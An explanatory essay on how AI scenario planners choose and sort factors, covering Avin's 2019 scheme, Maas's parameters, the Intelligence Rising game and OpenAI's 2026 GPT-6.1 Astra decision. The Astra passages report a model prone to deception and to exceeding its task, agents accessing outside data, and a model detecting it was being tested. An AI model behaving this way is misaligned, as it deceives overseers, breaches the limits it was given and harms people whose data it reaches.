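# How scenario planners sort the factors that shape advanced AI: development, deployment and landscape

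## What scenario analysis is and why its factors are sorted

Scenario analysis, or scenario planning, is a way of preparing for an uncertain future. Planners describe several plausible ways events could unfold, work out what each would mean for them, and look for plans that would work in more than one. Governments and companies use the method for long-term strategy and for emergencies. Researchers also apply it to advanced artificial intelligence (AI), where the range of possible futures is unusually wide. Scenario writers must decide which features of the world to vary and which to hold fixed, and much of what readers can learn from the scenarios depends on that decision.

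Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, set out the usual procedure for companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at a wide variety of cognitive tasks. A group picks a small number of driving forces, combines them in every consistent way, and writes a story about how each combination could come about. The group discusses the risks in each story and then its own strategies and emergency plans. Their textbook example concerns competition in an energy industry. Natural gas development may go well or badly, and the government may direct the industry or leave it alone, which makes four scenarios.

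A driving force of this kind is a *factor*, a feature of the world that can turn out in more than one way and that changes how the future unfolds. Other writers call it a driver, parameter, variable, dimension or uncertainty. Each way it can turn out is a *value*, so the government's approach to energy has two values in the example. A *scenario* is an internally consistent account of a possible future, built from one value for each chosen factor. Some factors, such as the number of years until AGI, are continuous, and planners divide them into a few values for convenience. One actor may be able to influence a factor that another must take as given. For example, a large government can help write international safety standards that a small company can only adapt to.

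### Scenarios and forecasts

A *forecast* states what will happen, or how likely it is. A scenario makes no such claim, and Koessler and Schuett warn that there is little evidence that scenarios produced in this way come true. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), written by the Government Office for Science for British officials, explains that most forecasting models project past trends forward. A modeller can change an assumption about economic growth to get high, middle and low results, but the model still treats the whole system as working in the same way. Over a long enough period the system may change, and then the projection fails. The toolkit illustrates this with a cone that widens with distance from the present. Current trends run along its middle line, and scenarios explore the space around it.

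In early 2024 Convergence Analysis, a research organisation concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, argued that people who work on AI policy needed scenarios because forecasting had served them badly. Part of its evidence was disagreement among experts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, whose answers to almost every question varied widely. The answers also depended on the wording. When researchers were asked when unaided machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, the combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. When they were asked about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Wording may not explain the whole gap, since only the task question told respondents to assume that science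 would continue without major disruption. The task question alone gives a cleaner comparison. Respondents asked to name a year for a given probability put a 50% chance 17 years away, while those asked to name a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

Experienced forecasters had not done much better. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored a contest on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions. Of 111 questions, 69 had clear answers by June 2023. The pooled forecasts averaged 0.70, against 2.17 for all comparable questions on the site, on a scale where giving every outcome in the range equal probability scores zero. AI systems improved on benchmarks, the standard tests of their abilities, faster than forecasters expected, while computing power and the number of research papers grew more slowly.

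Convergence Analysis gave most weight to a 2022 tournament on threats to human survival, which brought together 169 people, including specialists and "superforecasters", who have strong records of prediction. They debated for months, with rewards for persuading one another, but the two groups still disagreed widely about the risk of extinction from AI. The organisers reviewed the results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025). By then, AI systems had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%. But participants who did well on the short-run questions held no distinctive view of the long-run risks, so the results could not show whose extinction forecasts to believe.

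Forecasters have since done better on some points. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* (2026) reviews the predictions that 421 people made about the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They were much less accurate about AI's effects in the world. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. The complaint of early 2024 is therefore too broad if it covers benchmark scores a year ahead. It is more defensible for AI's effects on the economy and public opinion, and for questions decades away, which nobody has yet been able to score. Scenario writers mostly deal with these matters.

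Convergence Analysis did not want to give up forecasting either. Most plans work in some scenarios and fail in others, so planners have to ask which scenarios are more likely. Scenarios also help planners find the questions worth forecasting. The organisation's research agenda, *AI Clarity* (2024), therefore splits the work into exploring scenarios and evaluating strategies across them.

### From a long list to a few factors

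A group that starts by listing everything that might matter soon has far more factors than it can use. The common remedy is driver mapping, which *Definitions of 12 Essential Futures Tools and the Scenario Planning Framework* describes, following the British toolkit. Participants chart each factor by how large its effect would be and how uncertain its course is. Factors that score high on both are *critical uncertainties*. Those with a large effect and a predictable course can go into every scenario as background, and those with a small effect can be dropped. *Scenarios*, a British government worksheet for facilitators, then allots 45 to 60 minutes for groups to turn their critical uncertainties into the axes of a grid. In an example from the Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* (2025), one axis is whether Britain leads or follows in innovation,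 and the other is whether nations are open or closed to one another.

Planners usually sort the factors before ranking them. The common headings in foresight work are social, technological, economic, environmental and political. British officials often add "legal", and analysts using the Government Analysis Function's *Horizon scanning and futures thinking tools for government analysts* watch for developments under each heading. The list would work equally well for a study of farming or transport, but for AI it is unbalanced, because the supply of computing power, the difficulty of controlling a system and the openness of its design all fall under "technological". This is one reason to use headings made for AI, such as the development, deployment and landscape factors of a 2019 scheme.

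### One factor, two factors, many factors

The simplest exercise varies a single factor. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, did this for the International Monetary Fund's magazine. Korinek (2023), in *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, varied the arrival of AGI and gave it three values:

- Business as usual: AI raises productivity, and the workers it displaces move into jobs that are on average more productive.
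- AGI in 20 years: AI gradually becomes able to do all human work, and labour loses its value.
- AGI in five years: the same happens on a faster schedule.

The three values depend partly on whether there is a limit to the complexity of the tasks the human brain can learn. If there is no limit, people can keep moving to harder work as machines take over easier work, but if there is one, machines may reach it. Korinek's single factor therefore covers both whether machines reach that limit and when. In the economic model behind the article, wages rise at first in all three scenarios, then collapse in the two with AGI as the economy gets close to it.

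Korinek gave each of the three scenarios a probability above 10%, which shows that scenario analysis can include forecasts. These loose estimates supported the advice that governments should test their tax systems and safety nets against all three. By October 2024, the timeline for the fast scenario had become "within 3-5 years" in Korinek's slides for the Joint Vienna Institute, *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI*.

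An exercise that varies one factor holds all the others fixed, whether or not its designers list them. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop that Korinek helped to organise at the International Monetary Fund in December 2025. The roughly 50 participants assumed that AI would be able to do a wide range of mental and manual work by the early 2030s. They varied only how fast the economy would adopt it, comparing a slow and uneven "baseline" with a "runaway" alternative. The assumption about AI's abilities settled in advance the question that had separated Korinek's scenarios in 2023. This let the group concentrate on taxes, banks and jobs, but the exercise offers no guidance for a world in which technical progress stalls.

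Scenarios built from two factors form a grid. Convergence Analysis made one by crossing Korinek's timelines with a factor from the AI company Anthropic. That factor is how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe, and its values are optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic. Much of the difficulty lies in alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its operators intend. Each factor has three values, so the grid has nine scenarios.

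| Difficulty of alignment | Business as usual | AGI in about 20 years | AGI in about 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
| Intermediate | Scenario 4 | Scenario 5 | Scenario 6 |
| Pessimistic | Scenario 7 | Scenario 8 | Scenario 9 |

The nine scenarios are not equally distinct. In the first column AGI does not arrive, at least for a long time, so the difficulty of aligning it matters less. The grid is mainly useful for showing effects that appear only when factors are combined. For example, scenario 2 is not necessarily better than scenario 3, even though 20 years may look better than five when timing is considered alone, because it leaves more time to prepare. If alignment is easy, AGI may do far more good than harm, which is a reason to have it sooner.

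Testing one factor alone can mislead, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that if alignment is easy, the outcome is worth 6 points if AGI takes 20 years and 10 if it takes five. If alignment is hard, the outcomes are worth −4 and −20. If easy and hard alignment are equally likely, the slow timeline averages (6 − 4) / 2 = 1 and the fast one averages (10 − 20) / 2 = −5. A planner who tests only the timeline will conclude that slower is better, even though the fast timeline is 4 points better when alignment is easy.

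A scenario grid grows quickly as factors are added, because the number of scenarios is the product of the numbers of values the factors can take. With three values per factor, four factors give 81 combinations and six give 729. Convergence Analysis put the limit for reasoning through every combination by hand at around four to six factors, depending on how many values each has.

Hua and Belfield ran into that limit in *Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under AI Development Scenarios* (2023). They asked whether the European Union's rules against cartels, abuse of market power and harmful mergers would still work as AI advanced. Four of their factors have three values each: the input that matters most to progress (algorithms, computing power or data), the speed of development, the capability of the systems, and the number of leading actors. A fifth, the nature of those actors and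 their relationship, has six values, since the actors may be companies or states and may compete or cooperate. Together, the factors produce 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 486 combinations. At an hour for each, one person would need about twelve weeks of full-time work. Their shorter version of the study, *Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under Different AI Development Scenarios* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), also considers whether an AI system is a single agent or a set of separate services. Even with only two values, that factor would double the total to 972.

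Hua and Belfield therefore considered the effect of each factor separately, all else being equal. Enforcement gets harder as capability rises, because a company could use advanced AI to conceal a cartel or the extent of its market power. Fast development also weakens enforcement, since a fine that arrives years later cannot bring back competitors who have left the market. If computing power is the scarce input, regulation is easier because regulators can measure it and order a company to share or sell it. A monopoly can also help regulators, because a single dominant firm's market power is easier to prove.

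These results are useful and a lawyer can check each of them, but several depend on one another. The advantage of facing a monopolist assumes that the monopolist is a company, since a state may be able to claim immunity from EU competition law altogether, and that the company is not capable enough to hide its dominance. The phrase "all else being equal" excludes both possibilities, which are among the cases a regulator would most want to examine. Larger studies use computers to look for such cases, as Kilian and colleagues did with fourteen factors and more than 15 million combinations.

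### What a sorting is for

Sorting the factors does not reduce the number of combinations. Hua and Belfield divided theirs into technical and non-technical factors and still had 486 combinations. The general method also doesn't help planners choose the factors, and Koessler and Schuett point out that this choice depends on what the participants know. Sorting partly makes up for that weakness in three ways.

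Sorting factors under headings helps planners notice what they have left out. If a group of engineers has listed factors under the technical heading but none under the other, they can see that they have forgotten companies and states. A factor that fits under none of the headings is still easy to miss.

Sorting the factors also divides the research among specialists. People who understand hardware can study whether computing power will stay scarce, while lawyers study when a state-owned developer counts as a business. But nobody may study the effects that fall under more than one heading, such as a monopolist using advanced AI to hide its dominance, which involves both technology and market structure.

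Finally, sorting the factors leaves a record of what the planners assumed. If they list every factor under its heading, with the value of each one they held fixed, later readers can tell a deliberate assumption from an oversight. For the December 2025 workshop, such a record would list capability under technology, with the single value "rapid progress to the early 2030s", and speed of adoption under the economy, with two values. A reader who doubts the assumption about capability can then see which scenarios are missing.

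## The 2019 scheme: development, deployment and landscape

The scheme that sorts factors into development, deployment and landscape comes from a half-hour talk. Shahar Avin, a researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, gave it in Puerto Rico on 4 January 2019. He was speaking at a workshop held by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, before its conference on "beneficial AGI". According to the programme in *Beneficial AGI 2019* (Gronlund, 2019), Avin spoke on "Exploring AGI scenarios", a panel discussed which "scenario ingredients" were most likely, and groups then worked on scenarios for an hour.

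The slides of the talk, the Future of Life Institute's *AGI strategy*, contain only headings, and Gronlund notes that there are no videos from the workshop. Any account of what the headings mean is therefore partly interpretation. The headings below are in Avin's words, but the explanations and examples are not.

### Bob and the four stories

Avin began by asking what Bob, the imaginary head of an AGI research and development laboratory, should do. Imagining a particular person gives planners a practical test for any proposed factor, since a factor matters to Bob only if a different value would change his best course of action. An official in charge of hospitals could apply the same test and get a different list of factors.

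Avin then named four stories that people tell about AGI: technological utopia, an arms race, malicious use, and existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. Each story suggests some advice. In an arms race, Bob might hurry or look for a truce. If malicious use is the main danger, he should be careful about whom he lets near the system. Unlike Korinek's three timelines, these stories can overlap, because an arms race describes how developers treat one another, malicious use describes what some users do, and utopia is an outcome. One world could contain an arms race, malicious use and a threat to human survival at once. Anyone who wants to compare the stories has to break them into parts, and a list of factors helps with that.

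Avin also described ways people had explored such futures. A single author can write a scenario, or a group of experts can hold workshops and publish a joint report. Researchers can chart trends in data or pool probability estimates on sites such as Metaculus. Avin included video games, among them one in which the player is an AI that makes paperclips. The slides end with scenario role-play, in which participants act out the decisions of people in a scenario. The list of factors comes just before this, so Avin probably meant it as raw material for the role-play.

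### Development factors

Inputs are the resources used to build a system. Matthijs Maas's literature review *Advanced AI Governance* (2023) mentions computing power, semiconductor manufacturing, data, skilled people and open-source software. If computing power is the scarce input, Bob needs money and a supplier of chips, and a government can hold him back by restricting either. If skilled people are scarce, he risks losing staff to a rival.

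"The nature of the problem" presumably refers to what it would take to build AGI. Maas distinguishes ten kinds of approach, from giving existing methods more computing power and data to simulating a human brain in fine detail. If more computing power and data are enough, Bob can roughly plan and budget for building AGI. If AGI requires a new idea, a small group elsewhere could have it next month, and no budget guarantees that Bob's laboratory will have it first. The heading may also cover how abruptly new abilities arrive. Maas collects research on this and on whether there will be advance warning. A sudden jump in abilities would leave Bob little time for testing.

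Avin put control, incentives and openness together on one slide. "Control" more likely means control over the project than the technical problem of keeping an AI system within its instructions, because safety has its own heading and the other two words describe how an organisation works. The project may answer to shareholders, a charity's board or a ministry. Incentives are the rewards those people get for moving fast or slowly, such as profit, prestige or national advantage. Openness is how much the laboratory publishes. Publishing lets outsiders check the work but also lets competitors copy it.

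The last development slide covers safety and security. Safety concerns whether the system does what its builders intend. Security concerns preventing theft and sabotage and, for more capable systems, containing the system itself. A laboratory can be good at one and bad at the other. For example, a criminal group may steal a well-behaved model, or a laboratory with strong security may build a deceptive one.

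### Deployment factors

Avin began the deployment list by repeating the earlier headings in one line, "All of the above (I/O, Control, Safety & Security)!" "I/O" is programmers' shorthand for input and output, and here it seems to refer to what goes into and comes out of a running system. Computing power is also an input to deployment. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 Pro tier in September 2026 after use of its new Astra model put pressure on its computing capacity. A laboratory with enough hardware to build a model can still be unable to serve everyone who wants to use it.

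Once a system is in use, control also means deciding who may use it and who can switch it off, and safety also includes what customers do with it. Avin's bracketed list omits the nature of the problem, incentives and openness, though "all of the above" presumably covers them.

Three deployment headings are new: generality, capability and domains of application. Capability is how well a system performs, and generality is how many kinds of task it can do. A chess program that can beat every human player but do nothing else has high capability and low generality. Domains of application are the areas in which people use a system, which may be fewer than the areas it could handle. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI offered the model to paying customers generally but kept its most powerful cybersecurity capabilities for a small group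 of trusted testers, so the domains differed between users of the same model.

Capability is an odd entry in this list because training largely determines it. It makes more sense if Avin meant the capability of the systems that people can use. A laboratory may have a stronger model than any it has released, and a scenario then needs separate capability values for the laboratory's best model and its best released model.

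### Landscape factors

The landscape list begins with the number and identity of the actors, followed by the relationships between them. Hua and Belfield later merged identity and relationship into one factor with six values. Keeping the two separate, as Avin did, makes it easier to imagine the same companies moving from rivalry to cooperation. International relations have their own heading, and they can matter even if no government is building AGI. For example, two companies in countries hostile to each other may be unable to share safety research even if both want to.

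The remaining headings are society and culture, the economy, the environment, and security. Public trust in AI companies would belong under society and culture, and investors' willingness to fund another year of research under the economy. "Environment" probably means the natural environment, which could affect Bob through the energy supply or a climate disaster that takes up governments' attention. Security at this level would be war, crime and terrorism, whereas security under development is the protection of Bob's laboratory.

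These headings resemble the usual foresight list, except that Avin expanded "technological" into two categories, which suits AI better, and narrowed "political" to international relations. Domestic law and regulation have no entry, although a planner could include a regulator among the actors. This is a serious omission for a laboratory head, since a licensing law could determine what Bob does with a finished model.

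The scheme also gives no values for its factors. If each item counts separately, there are seven factors under development, the same seven and three more under deployment, and seven under landscape (taking "number and identity" and "society and culture" as one each). With only two values each, these 24 factors would make 2²⁴ combinations, or about 16.8 million. Planners can use Avin's list as a reminder of what to consider, but they still need another way to choose the few factors they will vary.

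### How the workshop used the three elements

The day after the talk, Jessica Cussins, an AI policy specialist at the institute, reported on the session to the full conference. In *Strategy Workshop Summary*, she repeated the question about Bob, who now led a company, and named development, deployment and landscape as the three elements to consider in advising him. The role-play covered probable, possible and surprising futures.

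Participants were frustrated because they felt they had too few tools, even in positions that seemed very powerful. Poor coordination between sectors, and sometimes within a single group, also frustrated them and made it harder to act decisively. They had more influence over events when they set up channels for monitoring and communication. Cussins also reported that global players had reasons to cooperate, both to gain the benefits of the technology and to prevent catastrophe.

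Both frustrations have more to do with the landscape than with the technology. Bob can decide how much to spend on safety, what to publish and when to release a model, but whether those decisions do much good depends on rivals and governments he doesn't control. He can choose many of the development and deployment factors, while most landscape factors are outside his control. A head of government is partly in the opposite position, able to change the law but not to choose a training method.

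An hour of role-play is weak evidence about real power, because real laboratory heads have lawyers, lobbyists and months to act. The players may also have cooperated because they had all come to a meeting about making AGI beneficial.

A panel then discussed "connections between scenario variables". It asked who the relevant actors are and how stable that set will be, whether current institutions work for people, and how policies for today's AI could connect with those needed in future. These are good questions about the landscape, and the second partly fills the gap left by domestic law. But none of them is about how one factor changes another, for example whether a laboratory with fewer rivals would spend more on safety.

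The ten action items had a similar emphasis. They included anonymous markets for whistleblowing, ways for AI organisations to show credibly that they can be trusted, and a regime of private regulators. One of the few that dealt directly with AI systems was better documentation of how machine-learning models perform and what effects they have.

### Factors that belong under two headings

Safety and openness each appear under both development and deployment because the two versions can take different values. One laboratory may publish its research but keep its model private, while another may hide its methods but release an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Under a single "openness" factor, both laboratories would count as half open, although they create different risks. Publishing research helps rivals build their own systems, whereas a laboratory that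 releases an open-weight model gives up control over who uses it.

Safety requirements can also be split between development and deployment, as they are in the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. If a model reaches the "High" threshold, OpenAI must put sufficient safeguards in place before deploying it. If a model still under development reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". This is presumably because a sufficiently capable model can do harm before release if it escapes or is stolen.

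OpenAI has since had to deal with such a model, the upcoming Astra. In August 2026 it paused some of its work on models after finding that Astra posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and reward. A planner who listed safety only under deployment could not classify either the pause or the proposal.

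Internal use is harder to sort. Suppose Bob's engineers use an unreleased model every day to write code. If deployment begins when customers get access, they are still developing it, but if deployment begins when people rely on the system for real work, they have deployed it. Recent practice is closer to the second definition. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the life of a model into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the company keeps the model in a closed-off computing environment. During internal deployment it tests alignment and monitors behaviour closely, and during external deployment it adds protection against misuse and misalignment on a large scale. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025) also treats internal use as a separate stage. Its survey questions for AI companies cover whether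 outside safety tests came before or after broad internal deployment, and how much testing the companies require for it.

The choice of heading affects which dangers a planner will notice. If internal use counts as development, a scenario in which Bob withholds his model appears to involve no deployment, and a planner may overlook the people the model could still harm. Jackson (2026) writes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that OpenAI had repeatedly failed to secure its models internally, and that its agents had targeted outside organisations and accessed Australian government medical data.

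It seems better to treat internal use as deployment to a small group. The access factor can then range from nobody, through the laboratory's own staff, chosen customers and the general public, to anyone who downloads the weights. A list of headings still cannot show how deployment feeds back into development when staff use a model to help build its successor.

### Maas's technical, deployment and governance parameters

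Four years after Avin's talk, Maas also sorted the factors that shape advanced AI into three groups. Maas calls these factors *strategic parameters*, features of the world that largely determine what kind of problem advanced AI poses for governance. According to Maas, many disagreements about AI policy stem from different views of these parameters. The definition is close to that of a factor, but Maas was organising a body of research and did not need to combine the parameters into scenarios.

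Technical parameters include what form advanced AI will take, when it will arrive, how it might cause harm and how hard alignment is. Governance parameters concern the conditions for intervening, such as public opinion, trust in developers and the laws that would apply by default. Deployment parameters will surprise readers who know Avin's scheme, because under this heading Maas reviews work on the size and location of the research field, the inputs to AI, the supply chain, how cautious the developers are, and advances in neighbouring technologies such as cryptography. The aim is to find out who is likely to build and deploy the most advanced systems first.

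| Matter | Place in the 2019 scheme | Place in the 2023 review |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the computing power, data and talent | Development | Deployment |
| What it takes to build AGI | Development | Technical |
| How cautious the developers are | Development | Deployment |
| How general the systems are | Deployment | Technical |
| Customs about releasing models | Deployment | Governance |
| How many developers there are, and who they are | Landscape | Deployment |
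| Effects on the economy and international stability | Landscape | Technical |
| Public opinion | Landscape | Governance |
| Domestic law and regulation | No heading | Governance |

Some of these placements are open to argument, since Avin did not define the headings, but "deployment" clearly covers different ground in the two schemes. Avin used it for a stage in the life of a system, while Maas uses it for the players who will reach that stage and what they bring to it. If a government restricts the export of advanced chips, it changes a deployment parameter in Maas's scheme, because different companies may now be first to deploy. In Avin's scheme it changes an input to development, which comes before any decision about how to release a model. Two analysts could therefore agree that "deployment factors matter most" while one was thinking of release policy and the other of chip factories.

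Maas also divides research on inputs between two categories. Research on how much computing power a transformative system would need falls under the technical parameters, because it helps estimate when such a system might arrive, while research on who has that computing power falls under the deployment parameters. This distinction would also be useful in Avin's scheme, where "inputs" could mean either the amount needed or who has it.

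Maas's arrangement suits his readers, who want to govern AI and need to know whose decisions they must influence. Avin's categories follow the order in which Bob meets his problems and are easier to apply to a single decision about a single model.

### Sorting the GPT-6.1 Astra decision

OpenAI made such a decision in September 2026. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed on 28 September it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October.

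The reasons OpenAI gave belong mainly under development. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests. Jackson reports that it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do in pursuit of a task. OpenAI will keep using the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, which suggests it expects to correct the faults with further training. That bears on the nature of the problem. On control, the company seems to have decided alone. On incentives, the cancellation was awkward for OpenAI because its annual event for developers was due the next day.

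The deployment facts concern what the model could do and who would get it. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in work without human help. The cancellation means that no one outside OpenAI will get the model. Beaumont (2026), in the Associated Press report *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, calls the decision a delay. Both descriptions are partly right, because this version will not be released but its base model will be used in others. Use by OpenAI's own staff is a separate matter. Ray reports Jain as saying that OpenAI wanted its models to be safe both while they were in-house and once customers had them.

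In the landscape category, Jackson names Anthropic, Google, SpaceXAI and Meta as competitors with reasons to take advantage of the gap, and notes that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Siddiqui reports that earlier in the month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories, though agreement looked difficult. According to Axios, Anthropic had insisted in August that its safety measures were good enough for it to carry on. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and AI executives were due to meet President Donald Trump the day after the announcement. No regulator was responsible for deciding whether the model was safe enough to release.

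If Bob were in charge of this model, he would have to either release it with known faults or fall behind his rivals while he fixed it. Changing one factor at a time, while keeping the others as reported, shows how much his choice depends on each one.

Safety is one of the factors under development. If the model had passed its alignment tests, Bob would lose his main reason for holding it back but still face competitors and waiting customers, so he would probably release it and focus on how to do so. Axios reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra had reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, so a stronger successor would probably need heavy safeguards even if it behaved well. Bob should also treat "passed the tests" and "is safe" as different values, because he can observe only the first. Jackson notes that when Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, the model often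 appeared to detect that it was in a simulation. A model that detects a test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

If the model has failed its tests, as before, but access can vary, which is a deployment factor, Bob could offer the model to a few chosen organisations, as OpenAI did at first with GPT-6 Astra. He would then have to decide whom to admit and how closely to watch them, instead of choosing only between full release and none. But a limited release would help less here than it did with the earlier model. GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity skills were a worry partly because of what users might do with them, and choosing users carefully reduces that danger. With GPT-6.1 Astra, the worry was the model's own conduct, since it could deceive even careful customers and exceed its instructions. Restricting access would not correct that fault, though it would reduce the number of places where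 it could cause problems, and close monitoring might catch some of them.

For the landscape, suppose the rival laboratories had agreed to Altman's pause. Customers could still leave for a model already on the market, but no competitor would release a better one while Bob repaired his. Bob would lose much less by waiting, so withholding the model would be the easy choice. It would be harder to know whether the others were keeping their word, since a laboratory could stop releasing models but keep training them in private. Bob would need the kind of monitoring and communication that the workshop players found useful in 2019. He would also have to decide whether the pause applied to his own staff's use of the model.

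A different change in the landscape could take the release decision away from Bob. Jackson argues that governments should assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release, because companies have strong financial reasons to be reckless. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with approval customer by customer. This is only a partial precedent, because it was a request and covered one model. If the law required approval for every model, Bob could no longer release GPT-6.1 Astra on his own authority, however much the market rewarded it. He would have to decide what evidence to give the regulator and, unless the law also covered internal use, whether his engineers could use the model while they waited for an answer.

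## Intelligence Rising: the factors turned into a role-play game

Avin's 2019 list names the factors without specifying how a change in one affects the others. The talk closed with role-play, and later that year Avin and several colleagues built a game on the same idea. In Intelligence Rising, teams act as governments and technology companies while AI advances towards the point where it transforms society. The designers had to decide who or what gives each factor its value, which a list can leave unspecified.

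### The gap in Avin's survey of methods

*Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024; first published in 2019) compares the methods people use to think about where AI is going. Fiction is the best known, and Avin thinks there is too much of it. Novelists and film-makers can imagine anything, but they have to entertain, which pushes them towards extremes. Films also need something to show, such as a robot, even if the more likely system is software that nobody can see.

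Scholars working within one discipline argue carefully, but their predictions tend to be poor and are hard to combine with work from other fields. Expert surveys record what experts believe but not why, and the respondents may all be wrong in the same way. Past trends in data are largely beyond dispute, but an emerging technology may not follow them. Groups from several disciplines take a wider view, but they miss things when their brief is narrow, and a broad brief becomes unmanageable.

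In most of these methods the audience only reads, watches or answers questions. Avin also wanted methods that let people work out a future together. Workshops for experts and the public do this, but they are expensive, and Avin knew of none on the long-term future of AI. Video games let players choose only among the options their developers programmed. Hobbyists had a few role-playing games about machines, but these had much the same faults as fiction. Avin concluded that there was still a need for role-play that was both realistic and engaging.

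The gap in the survey is a reason to try role-play, but it doesn't show that role-play works. Avin also lists the method's weaknesses. Gaps in the players' knowledge can derail a session, and much depends on the facilitator's skill. The project itself began before the survey. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) traces it to July 2017, when Avin tried an unstructured exercise with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. According to CSER's web page about the game, *Intelligence Rising*, a three-person role-play at the institute that year "did not end well". The survey supplied an argument for turning such exercises into a proper game, and a five-day design workshop in Oxford in late summer 2019 produced the first structured version.

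### Players, turns and dice

*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) reports on more than 30 events with between three and 70 participants. Most were free-form: players chose their own roles and took any action they could think of, and a facilitator decided the outcome. Players had to be realistic without being too cautious, so about one in ten of their actions was meant to be one they thought had only a 10% chance of happening. One session, with three players as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union, ended in 2035 with 17.1% unemployment, a universal basic income and an AGI of disputed safety. The sessions varied so much that it was hard to find patterns in them, and games with fixed roles and rules are easier to compare.

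The structured game has eight roles in four organisations. The American and Chinese governments each have a president and a defence minister. Google's parent company, Alphabet, and its Chinese counterpart, Tencent, each have a chief executive and a head of the AI laboratory. The laboratory head's job is roughly the one Avin gave to Bob. The designers fixed the number and identity of the actors but left the relationships between them to the players.

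Each turn represents one or two years, and a session usually lasts four to eight turns. Players negotiate, then decide on public and private actions, and the facilitator announces how the world has changed. In the first tabletop version, all teams choose their actions before learning what the others have chosen. Each team gets only two policy actions a turn, so a government that uses both on a trade dispute has none left for AI safety.

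Research follows a technology tree, in which players must complete earlier technologies before later ones become available. The tree represents the nature of the problem because it sets out what advanced AI requires and in what order. Teams advance by spending "talent", the game's main input. Each turn, a team divides its limited talent between research and developing products and capabilities, and decides whether to work openly or in secret.

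Dice determine whether a project succeeds, with one die for each unit of talent. In the later rules, which Intelligence Rising's *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures* sets out for players, a 5 or 6 is a success, so each die has a one-in-three chance. If one success were enough to complete a project, the chance of completing it with *n* units of talent would be 1 − (2/3)ⁿ. This would be 33% for one unit, 70% for three and 91% for six, with each extra unit adding less than the one before.

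Cards show what each technology makes possible. In the players' briefing, a general language model adds one unit of talent, a text-completion product adds one to the budget, and automated propaganda adds one to "soft power", the ability to persuade and attract. Players choose which uses of AI to pursue, which is a deployment factor, but the designers fixed the effects of each use. The language model card also creates a feedback loop, because the added talent improves the odds of the next research success.

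The game has no policy cards, and players invent their own policies, such as taxing a technology company, breaking it up or spying on it. This gives domestic law a place in the game that it lacked in Avin's list. The facilitator judges whether a policy works, sometimes using a random number. The 2020 game also has a measure called "world chaos", which combines several landscape factors into one number for global instability. It covers side effects of AI such as governments neglecting inequality or climate change because of excitement about the technology.

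The 2020 paper gives no rule for winning. At the end of a session, the facilitator revealed what had happened in secret, and players discussed how well they had met the goals of their roles. The online version, which the game's designers began testing in April 2020, added formal endings. A team wins if one of its powers (military, soft, cyber or budget) stays three points above the next highest for a full turn. It also wins if it safely develops AGI or "comprehensive AI services", separate systems that together could do as much. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero, or if anyone develops such a system without enough safety.

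| Rule | Factor it represents | Who or what sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Four organisations with fixed roles | Number and identity of actors (landscape) | Designers |
| Negotiations, alliances and treaties | Relationships, international relations (landscape) | Players |
| Order of technologies on the tree | Nature of the problem (development) | Designers |
| Supply of talent | Inputs (development) | Designers at first, then players' actions |
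| Success of a research project | Nature of the problem (development) | Dice, with better odds for more talent |
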